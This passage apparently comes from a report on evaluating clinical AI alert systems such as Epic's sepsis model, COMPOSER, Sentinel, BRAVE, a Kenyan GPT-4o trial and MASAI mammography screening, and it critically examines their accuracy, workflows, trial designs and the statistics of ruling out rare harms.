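The score runs from 0 to 100. A patient who scored 20 would trigger an alert under Michigan's threshold but not under the other three. If Michigan used Atlanta's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

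The last two columns show the number needed to evaluate (1 divided by the PPV), which is how many flags staff would have to check to find a correct one. The 69 are flags, not patients. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient who stays above the threshold for three hours accounts for 12 flags. Staff would get close to that many alerts only if the hospital let every high score trigger one.

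The model also finds a smaller share of septic patients than a sensitivity of 60% suggests. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic during that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases in advance. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill when they arrived, in which case an alert would have added little.

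The study counted patients as septic only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so its figures leave out untreated sepsis. An alert could also appear correct only because it prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals adopted version 2, so this effect was probably small.

When the four health systems replaced version 1, they changed the model that triggered the alerts but not the rest of the workflow. Comparing deaths before and after the switch could have nearly isolated the effect of a better model. But Wong and colleagues designed their study to measure accuracy and did not examine whether patients did better.

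### Counting patients or counting predictions

Accuracy figures for the same alert can differ widely depending on what the evaluator counts. Suppose a model scores two patients, Ann and Ben, once an hour. Ann develops sepsis in hour 20 of her stay, and her score is above the alert threshold at hours 6, 7, 8, 18 and 19. Ben never develops sepsis, but his score is above the threshold for five hours in a row.

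If an evaluator counts patients, the model has one correct flag (Ann) and one false flag (Ben), so its sensitivity is 100% and its PPV is 50%. An evaluator might instead count predictions, and treat a high score as correct only if sepsis began within four hours of it. Only two of the ten high scores meet this criterion, so the PPV is 20%. The model should also have flagged Ann at hours 16 and 17, so its sensitivity is 50%.

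Counting patients makes sense if a flag puts someone on a list for closer observation during the rest of their stay. If a nurse has to decide whether the patient needs attention now each time an alert appears, counting predictions better reflects the nurse's experience.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, where version 2 of Epic's sepsis model was running silently and without local tuning. Counting by stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. Counting by prediction, with an eight-hour horizon, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

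Part of the gap arises because the usual way of counting patients treats those with and without sepsis differently. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, so earlier false alarms weren't counted. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Septic patients stayed a median of 6.8 days, but half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

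Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they counted predictions, to an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour horizon. Their hospitals had tuned the model, and they analysed the scores differently, so the Boston figure does not depend on the software alone.

Hospitals usually silence repeated alerts for a while. Eight hours of silence after each alert would reduce the ten alerts about Ann and Ben to three, with two for Ann, at hours 6 and 18, and one for Ben. But if Ann's early false alarm had come at hour 12, the silence would have lasted until hour 20 and hidden both useful alerts.

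Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours and found that the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this is because patients who eventually develop sepsis often have high scores early on, so their later alerts are especially likely to fall within a silent period. The simulation may overstate the harm to care, since a nurse who gets an early alert might watch the patient more closely for the rest of the day. Still, a hospital that checks only the model's raw scores could miss the problem. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score trigger an alert during the silent period, though this would bring back some false alerts.

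### What happened after the San Diego launch

The two San Diego emergency departments see about 100,000 patients a year. After the launch, COMPOSER produced an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, which is probably too few to cause much alert fatigue. Nurses closed 5.9% of the alerts without replying, and that share stayed about the same for the five months of the study.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They used a Bayesian structural time-series model to forecast what monthly sepsis mortality would have been without the launch. They based the forecast on the trend in mortality before the launch and on how mortality had varied with other factors, including the season, the number of visits, COVID-19 infections, and patients' ages and other illnesses.

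The forecast was that 11.39% of septic patients would die in hospital, with a 95% interval of 9.79% to 13.00%, but 9.49% did. The difference corresponds to 22 lives saved, with a range of about three to 40 based on the interval.

The result depends heavily on the forecast. Mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points from its pre-launch level of 10.3%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The other 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from a predicted rise that did not happen. A rise was plausible, because the five months after the launch included most of a winter, when septic patients tend to do worse. But the forecasting method had less than two years of data for estimating the seasonal pattern, all from the pandemic period.

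The alerts also seem too few to have saved so many people. In earlier tests, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. If that held after the launch, the roughly 1,100 alerts would have reached about 220 septic patients, a fifth of all septic patients. To save 22 of them, the alerts would have had to lower their mortality by ten percentage points, when the expected mortality among all septic patients was only 11.4%. Perhaps the alerts reached much sicker patients than average, or were more accurate than in the earlier tests, since the developers had adjusted the algorithm during the silent trial. Otherwise, much of the apparent benefit must have come from something else, such as greater awareness of sepsis among staff or an error in the forecast.

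The alerts could also have changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and the number of patients who met it rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If alerts led doctors to treat milder infections, the mortality rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. In the extreme case where all 110 or so additional patients would have survived anyway, mortality among the others was about 10.5%, no better than before the launch. Patients' initial organ damage and other illnesses were similar in the two periods, which is some evidence against this explanation.

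Boussina and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how the alerts could have helped. Compliance with the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments with deadlines, was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse replied to the alert by promising to notify the doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical test results, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse gave that reply and 14.5 hours if the nurse answered "no infection suspected".

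Nurses were presumably more likely to call a doctor about patients who looked infected, though, and those patients would have got antibiotics sooner anyway. The figures support this. Compared with patients whose alerts got no reply, patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify the doctor, and about 19 hours sooner when the nurse replied that treatment or a workup was already in progress. The alert can't have done much to speed up care that had begun before the nurse answered it.

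Bundle compliance rose in both departments, but mortality fell significantly only at the hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients, and not at the specialist referral centre. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that the referral centre's patients may have had other illnesses that made prompt treatment less effective. They add that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew researchers were watching, so compliance could decline later.

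As with the emergency triage software, other changes at about the same time could explain part of the result. Boussina and colleagues say that no other improvement projects were under way, but the launch itself included training sessions and frequent feedback to nurses. Both departments started using the alert at the same time, so neither could serve as a comparison. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a Canadian evaluation of alerts from a system called CHARTwatch did have a comparison group, because it followed wards with and without the alerts over the same period.

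### Patients COMPOSER declines to score

Before scoring a patient, COMPOSER condenses the patient's data into a short numerical summary. It then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to compare this with stored summaries of septic and non-septic patients from its training data. If the summary isn't similar enough to either group, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. This can happen because the patient is unusual, or because results are wrong or missing.

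In the emergency department data that Shashikumar and colleagues studied, COMPOSER abstained in 14% to 16% of its assessments of patients without sepsis, and in 7% to 10% for those approaching sepsis. These abstentions typically left only about 1% of septic patients with no score at all during the hours when an alert could have helped.

In an emergency department at a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. In a department with 20 beds, that would mean about three false alarms every four hours instead of 14. However, the simpler network differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. The PPV was nearly the same, at 13.4% for COMPOSER and 13.0% for the other network, so nurses would get fewer alerts but each one would be about as likely to be false.

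Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-scoring one. They suggest separating cases with a lot of missing data so that staff can order the missing tests.

To reduce false alarms, the later version of COMPOSER sends uncertain cases to a language model, which looks for more information in the patient's notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reported a PPV of 52.9%, or about one false alert for every true one, at a sensitivity of 72.1%. Reviewers found that 62% of the false alerts they checked were for patients who had a bacterial infection, so a doctor's visit may have been worthwhile anyway. These results measure accuracy and don't show whether fewer patients died.

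### Trials of other alerts

Another well-known sepsis alert is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it compares faster and slower responses and can't show what the model added. It is also weak evidence that faster responses lower mortality. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias because clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients with more obvious infections.

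Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. In a trial in Thailand described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of septic patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of the others. This is good evidence that the alerts sped up treatment, but it doesn't show whether faster treatment saved lives. Amusa and colleagues cite a multi-site trial called CONCERN, in which wards with an early warning system had 35.6% lower mortality and 11.2% shorter stays. They also cite a trial in which hospitals introduced a digital warning system in stages and saw no change in mortality, length of stay or admissions to intensive care.

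These systems differ in their models, their alerts and the staff who respond, so a hospital can't tell from the results alone which difference matters.

### Nurses who screen the alerts first

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses a model called the Advance Alert Monitor to estimate the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. Its alerts go first to a team of nurses rather than straight to ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluated the system at 19 hospitals in northern California.

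In an earlier pilot at two other hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their dashboards. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* describes how Kaiser removed these displays when it expanded the programme. Now, if the estimated risk reaches 8%, a nurse at a remote site reviews the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, who can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks that the team follows through. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) explains that the early warning also gives staff time to match care to the patient's goals.

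This arrangement suits a large organisation. Across the 19 hospitals, about 34 patients a day crossed the threshold for the first time, or fewer than two per hospital. One remote team can cover all 19 hospitals, but a single hospital could hardly justify paying specialist nurses to wait for two alerts a day.

The hospitals started the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar calculated what the scores would have been at hospitals that had not yet started, and compared patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one. This comparison is better than San Diego's because staff couldn't affect who was included by diagnosing more patients. Among patients who crossed the threshold, 30-day mortality was 15.8% at hospitals with the programme and 20.4% at hospitals without it. After adjustment for how ill patients were and for trends over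 time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

The model's AUROC was 0.82, and at the chosen threshold it detected only 49% of patients who deteriorated, so the good results may owe a lot to the nurses. The rapid-response nurses were on duty day and night and had no regular patients of their own. The study can't isolate the nurses' effect, because hospitals got the model, the remote team and the new procedures together. A hospital with the same nurses and a much simpler score might have done just as well.

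Escobar couldn't find what staff had done differently, either. Treatments and the monitoring of vital signs were similar with and without the programme, although fewer patients died without a palliative care referral. A general change in hospital culture could still explain the results. Intensive care admissions fell by 6% even among patients who never crossed the alert threshold, whom no alert could have helped directly. But their mortality hardly changed, so any general improvement must have mainly helped the sickest patients.

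The order in which hospitals joined also leaves some doubt about the result. Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals. The first four supplied 60% of the patients treated under the programme, so the result is much weaker evidence about the hospitals that joined last.

An earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar cites, came closer to isolating the effect of an alert. A computer identified patients at risk in both groups but alerted staff about only one group. Patients in that group went home sooner, but they were no less likely to die or need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed an effect on deaths. To isolate the remote nurses' contribution, researchers would need to give two groups of hospitals the same model and send the alerts through the nurses in only one.

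### Two systems at Duke

Duke University's hospitals have used both direct alerts and a nurse-run dashboard. Amusa and colleagues describe a study of 85,322 patients in which Duke sent automatic alerts based on the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system for vital signs. Duke's system sent 175,357 alerts in a year, including more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the study found no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

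In November 2018, Duke's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model that displays patients on a mobile dashboard monitored by rapid-response nurses. During a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Because the dashboard doesn't interrupt anyone, the system relies on nurses who have the time to watch it and the authority to contact the patient's doctors. Duke defined these roles in advance and ran repeated training sessions.

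Amusa and colleagues report that compliance with the three-hour sepsis bundle doubled after the launch. This must refer to the share of patients who got every element on time, since 62% were already getting antibiotics within three hours and that figure couldn't double. The improvement could have come from the training, the nurses or the model. Boussina and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet reported whether Sepsis Watch improved patients' outcomes.

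Duke's experience doesn't establish that dedicated nurses work better than direct alerts, because Sepsis Watch also had a different model, a narrower purpose and far fewer patients to flag.

### A language model as the first reader

Patients with heart failure and other chronic illnesses can send a clinic readings from blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales at home, and someone then has to decide which readings matter. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) cites two heart failure trials that suggest patients' outcomes depend heavily on how staff respond. In Tele-HF, the average patient generated 35 alerts over six months that required staff to make contact, but staff had no set procedure for responding, and patients did no better than those receiving usual care. In TIM-HF2, doctors were available day and night and could change patients' medicines, and deaths fell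 by 30%.

Round-the-clock doctors are expensive, so AnsibleHealth built Sentinel to do the first review of each reading. Sentinel is an agent, a language model that chooses which information to look up. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools for retrieving data such as medications, earlier readings and clinical notes. It then classifies the reading as an emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (contact within a day), for review within 14 days, or not an issue.

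Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three clinicians from a panel of six judged each reading, and at least two of the three agreed on 467 readings. Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies and 92 of the 104 readings that needed contact within a day. It wrongly escalated 14% of the others. Fixed rules caught 102 of the 104 but wrongly escalated 41% of the others.

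When the researchers compared each clinician with two colleagues, Sentinel also caught more emergencies than the individual clinicians did, at 39 of 40 (97.5%) against 60%. Several limitations make this result less decisive. The 40 cases include repeats, because the same reading could appear in the comparisons for several clinicians. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries and typically spent seven to 28 seconds on a reading. All three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings, so the standard for a correct answer was uncertain.

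Two doctors later reviewed the 17 readings where Sentinel's rating of seriousness was furthest above the majority's, and eventually agreed that none was clearly an overreaction. They could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have swayed them. There was no similar review of the 38 readings that Sentinel rated as less serious than the majority did. The six clinicians on the original panel were co-authors of the paper.

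Sentinel worked on old readings and nobody acted on its answers, so this evidence isolates the model's judgement but doesn't test escalation. Sentinel classified 12.6% of the 500 readings as emergencies. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 readings a day would have to make about 126 calls a day, each within an hour of the reading. By the clinicians' majority verdict, only about 50 of those 1,000 readings would be emergencies. Kim and colleagues put the cost of Sentinel at $0.34 per reading, which doesn't include the staff to make the calls.

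## How can a whole workflow be tested, and how much can a trial show?

Sentinel did well on old readings, but nobody has yet tested what happens when clinic staff act on its ratings. A hospital could start with an analysis of what might go wrong, a simulation and a silent trial, none of which puts patients at risk. It could then let a few clinicians use the system with real patients, and finally run a randomised trial.

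### Hazard analysis and the safety case

A hazard analysis starts with a map of the workflow, from the data feed to the treatment. For each step, a team of clinicians and engineers asks how it could fail and what would happen to the patient. One common technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), uses a fixed list of prompts such as "none", "late" and "other than". In San Diego, one step is the nurse's message to the doctor. "None" would mean the nurse never sends it, "late" that the doctor reads it an hour afterwards, and "other than" that it goes to a doctor who has gone home. The team estimates how likely and how serious each failure is, chooses a control and records it in a hazard log.

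A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI alert, the main claim might be that it doesn't increase deaths among adults in one emergency department. That claim depends on smaller ones that each need evidence, such as that nurses see most alerts within 30 minutes. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) explains that two standards of England's National Health Service require a safety case and a hazard log. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their software.

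Researchers at the University of York have done much of the work on safety cases for clinical AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) sets out their general approach, which covers the whole system around the model and includes privacy and other ethical issues as well as safety. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* states that arguments about the AI function alone don't fully cover how clinicians and the AI work together, which is a reason to include the whole system.

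Staff can help find the hazards. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* gives the example of an intensive care infusion pump that adjusts drug doses by itself. Interviews and simulations might show that nurses need a way to override the pump, and regular practice at setting doses by hand in case it fails. York doesn't recommend relying on this feedback alone.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the approach to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. They first defined four clinical hazards. With such a list, testers can look for specific dangerous outputs from the model and try them out on staff.

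A hazard analysis can only include failures that somebody thinks of, and its likelihoods are usually estimates. Boeing's engineers considered that MCAS might push the plane's nose down when it shouldn't, but they were wrong about how pilots would respond. A hospital's safety case may contain similar assumptions about how nurses will respond, and the hospital has to test them by observing nurses at work.

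### Simulation with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can use a simulation to test whether staff would stop dangerous recommendations, producing as many as they need. In live care, such recommendations may be too rare to show how staff would respond, and deliberately adding more would be unethical.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports how often doctors did so in the simulated sepsis ward described earlier. The 38 physicians each saw four patients with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, and the researchers had invented all of the advice. The physicians chose doses, saw the advice and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

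The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice. A senior colleague would probably have rejected it, but on a real night shift one may not be free. In half of the unsafe cases, the experimenter playing the nurse argued for the AI's dose up to three times, but this rarely changed anyone's mind.

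If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would reject about 42 of them and let eight or nine through. They would also reject about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Some of those 275 rejections might be reasonable, since two different doses can both be safe, but a hospital would overlook all of them if it counted only the unsafe recommendations that doctors rejected.

Doctors on a real ward would probably catch unsafe advice less often than the physicians in the study did. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the result. The physicians were under no time pressure and knew that the tool had never been tested prospectively. They also saw unsafe advice in a third of cases, whereas a doctor who sees it once in 500 cases may have stopped looking for it.

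Less obviously wrong advice is a harder test. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six complex treatment decisions. Always following the recommendations would have led to the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3%, so they often chose well despite bad advice. Those who saw less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in only 42.9%. A hospital can use experiments like this to compare ways of presenting the same model's advice before building any of them into its records system.

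A simulation can't show how often the real model will give dangerous advice, or how carefully staff will check it after six months of routine use.

### Silent trials

A silent trial tests whether the model works on a hospital's current patients and live data. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50, no better than guessing. The team found changes in the mix of ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the format of the images. After they corrected for these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

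Besides measuring accuracy, the hospital can check for missing data, delays, differences between groups of patients, and patients for whom the model isn't suited, as *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends. It can also count the would-be alerts per shift, which gives managers an idea of the staff they will need.

A silent trial can't show how clinicians would respond to the model's output, because they don't see it. Alert fatigue, automation bias and false reassurance can begin only after launch. The model's accuracy can also be hard to establish for patients it doesn't flag, because clinicians might not test them for the condition.

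Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that some used measures with no clinical value and that no formal guidelines exist.

### Testing routing rules without changing care

A silent trial can also test a rule for using the model's scores, if the researchers set the rule beforehand. If they choose a threshold after seeing the results, they can usually find one that looks safe.

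Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, tested BRAVE, a model that analyses digital images of breast tissue. Under one rule, biopsies with a very low score would skip routine review by a pathologist. The researchers set each threshold on past cases, then locked the thresholds and the model. They then ran BRAVE on new, consecutive cases at three centres while pathologists worked as usual.

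The main safety measure was negative predictive value (NPV), the share of ruled-out cases that really are negative. Every threshold in the table had an NPV of 100% on the past cases.

| Task | Past cases | New cases | Share of new cases ruled out | NPV in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there cancer in the biopsy? | 168 | 882 | 76.9% | 95.3% |
| Is there cancer in tissue examined during surgery? | 101 | 107 | 70.1% | 97.3% |
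| Which type of cancer is in the removed tissue? | 240 | 156 | 78.8% | 100% |

The rule would have excluded about 678 biopsies from routine review, including about 32 of the 212 malignant ones (15%). Xu and colleagues say that BRAVE could "safely" exclude these cases, but few hospitals would accept such a rule. Because the trial was silent, it exposed the problem before any patient depended on the rule.

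The perfect result in the last row is weak evidence. Only three of the 156 patients had the rarer type of cancer, so the rule had at most three chances to miss it.

Another rule sends a biopsy for a second look if the pathologist has called it negative for a tumour marker but BRAVE's score is high. For Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells, the rule flagged six of the eight biopsies that pathologists had wrongly called negative. The paper reports 2.2 reviews for each of these six, or about 13 in total. But pathologists had called only 16 biopsies negative, so reviewing all of them would have covered all eight errors with two reviews per error. The calculation also assumes that the second pathologist would correct every error, which a silent trial can't test.

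In a separate test of human use, Xu and colleagues had eight pathologists read the same cases with and without BRAVE. The pathologists' average accuracy, with sensitivity and specificity weighted equally, was 88.5% without BRAVE and 95.1% with it. Because they examined every slide, the test can't show that it is safe to leave slides unread. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established a benefit to patients, which would require a trial in which BRAVE affects care.

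### The first live study

The next step is to show the output to a few clinicians treating real patients. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting such early studies. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, these studies should examine usability, automation bias, how often clinicians override the system, cases in which the model gives no answer, and unintended effects on the workflow.

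The software logs each output and response while researchers watch and interview the staff. They might find that nurses click "no infection suspected" just to clear the screen, or that the on-call doctor's phone has no signal in one part of the building. A hospital can fix such problems cheaply before a larger trial.

Trials of a whole workflow usually include too few cases to measure safety. Suppose a study produces 200 sepsis alerts, 40 of them correct, and staff act on 36 of the 40. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. If the model's sensitivity is 80%, it has missed only ten septic patients, too few for a useful estimate of how often staff catch the patients it misses. Staff may also be unusually careful while the system is new and researchers are present.

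Developers often skip stages of testing. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* looked at groups that had introduced models for predicting deterioration in hospital patients. It found that 71% reported a silent or other prospective evaluation and half reported a small clinical trial. The silent evaluations lasted an average of 4.4 months and the trials 10.1 months. Every group that reported lower mortality had run a small trial, but this may be because better-organised hospitals are more likely both to run trials and to reduce mortality. Only two groups used the same measures to report the model's performance before and after launch.

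### A randomised trial in Kenya

A randomised trial can show whether the whole workflow changes patient outcomes. It assigns AI-assisted care at random, and both groups receive care during the same months, which avoids the main weakness of COMPOSER's before-and-after comparison.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report such a trial, run at Penda Health's 16 clinics from April to July 2025. They tested a newer version of the tool from their earlier review of clinic records. Clinicians had to press a button to use the earlier version. In the newer one, GPT-4o checked their notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

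The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, assigning 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Officers who switched between working with and without the tool could hardly avoid carrying over what they had learned from the AI. Researchers phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure meant that the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

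The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, with an odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, saw 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic saw 90 with and 585 without. Two invented clinics show the effect:

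| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 43 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 30 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjustment removes this distortion by relying mainly on comparisons within clinics. Confirming that this happened in Kenya would require the failure rate at each clinic. Busy officers may also have contributed, since they influence the raw percentages more than the adjusted result.

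The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement. They also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That difference of 32 patients could matter because the groups had only 102 and 94 failures.

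### What the red alerts showed

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 cases. Even if the other 716 included all 82 neutral or unsafe outputs, 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice the panel considered safe. The main problem was therefore probably that officers ignored good advice or followed only part of it, which could help explain why the tool made so little difference to patients. The review can't show how many patients should have triggered a red alert but didn't.

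The panel linked no serious adverse event to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe the assistance as "safe" in their abstract, but they warn in their discussion that finding no difference between the groups is not evidence of equal safety. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the odds of these events to almost a doubling.

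### When the AI decides how many people look

Researchers can run a non-inferiority trial to show that a new workflow is not meaningfully worse than the old one. They set a margin in advance for how much worse a result they would tolerate, then test whether the data rule out anything beyond it. The Swedish MASAI trial set a margin for missed breast cancers, but the Kenyan trial did not set one for safety.

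In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that in the MASAI trial, one radiologist read mammograms with an AI score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. A score below 10 removed the second reading, leaving only one radiologist to find any cancer, whereas the AI in Kenya added a check to ordinary care. In a Norwegian study, 13% of the cancers that screening had found got a score below 10 from the software version used in MASAI.

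*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93 women).

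The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end had to be below 1.20 to meet the 20% margin, and it narrowly did. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

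Screening also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. This raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But the 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women were accompanied by a drop of only 0.2 per 1,000 in interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding some of them early may save lives, while others might never have made the woman ill. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so it can't separate these two groups.

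MASAI supports its routing rule much more strongly than BRAVE's silent trial supports skipping biopsy review. The Swedish radiologists actually worked under the rule, knowing that some mammograms would have no second reader. The rule was also more cautious, since a person still looked at every image.

### How rare a harm can a trial rule out?

Suppose a harm affects a share p of patients. If patients are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

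(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A trial with 3,000 patients and no cases of harm therefore excludes only rates above 1 in 1,000. A clinic network with 200,000 visits a year could still harm up to 200 people annually.

The same formula helps to explain BRAVE's missed cancers. On past cases, its biopsy rule excluded 140 biopsies and missed no cancer, so the upper bound on the share of excluded biopsies that were malignant was 3/140, or about 2%. On new cases, the share was 4.7%. The bound was too low because the researchers had chosen a threshold that missed no cancer in those same 140 biopsies. Cancer was also more common in the new cases, at 24% compared with 16% in the older dataset.

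Patients who see the same clinician aren't fully independent. An officer who misunderstands the red signal may make the same mistake many times, while a colleague never makes it. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one clinician's patients are, from 0 to 1. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. The 4,693 patients in the AI group are then equivalent to about 3,130 independent patients. If the tool seriously harmed none of them, the trial rules out rates of serious harm above roughly 1 in 1,000, whereas 4,693 independent patients would rule out rates above 1 in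 1,560.

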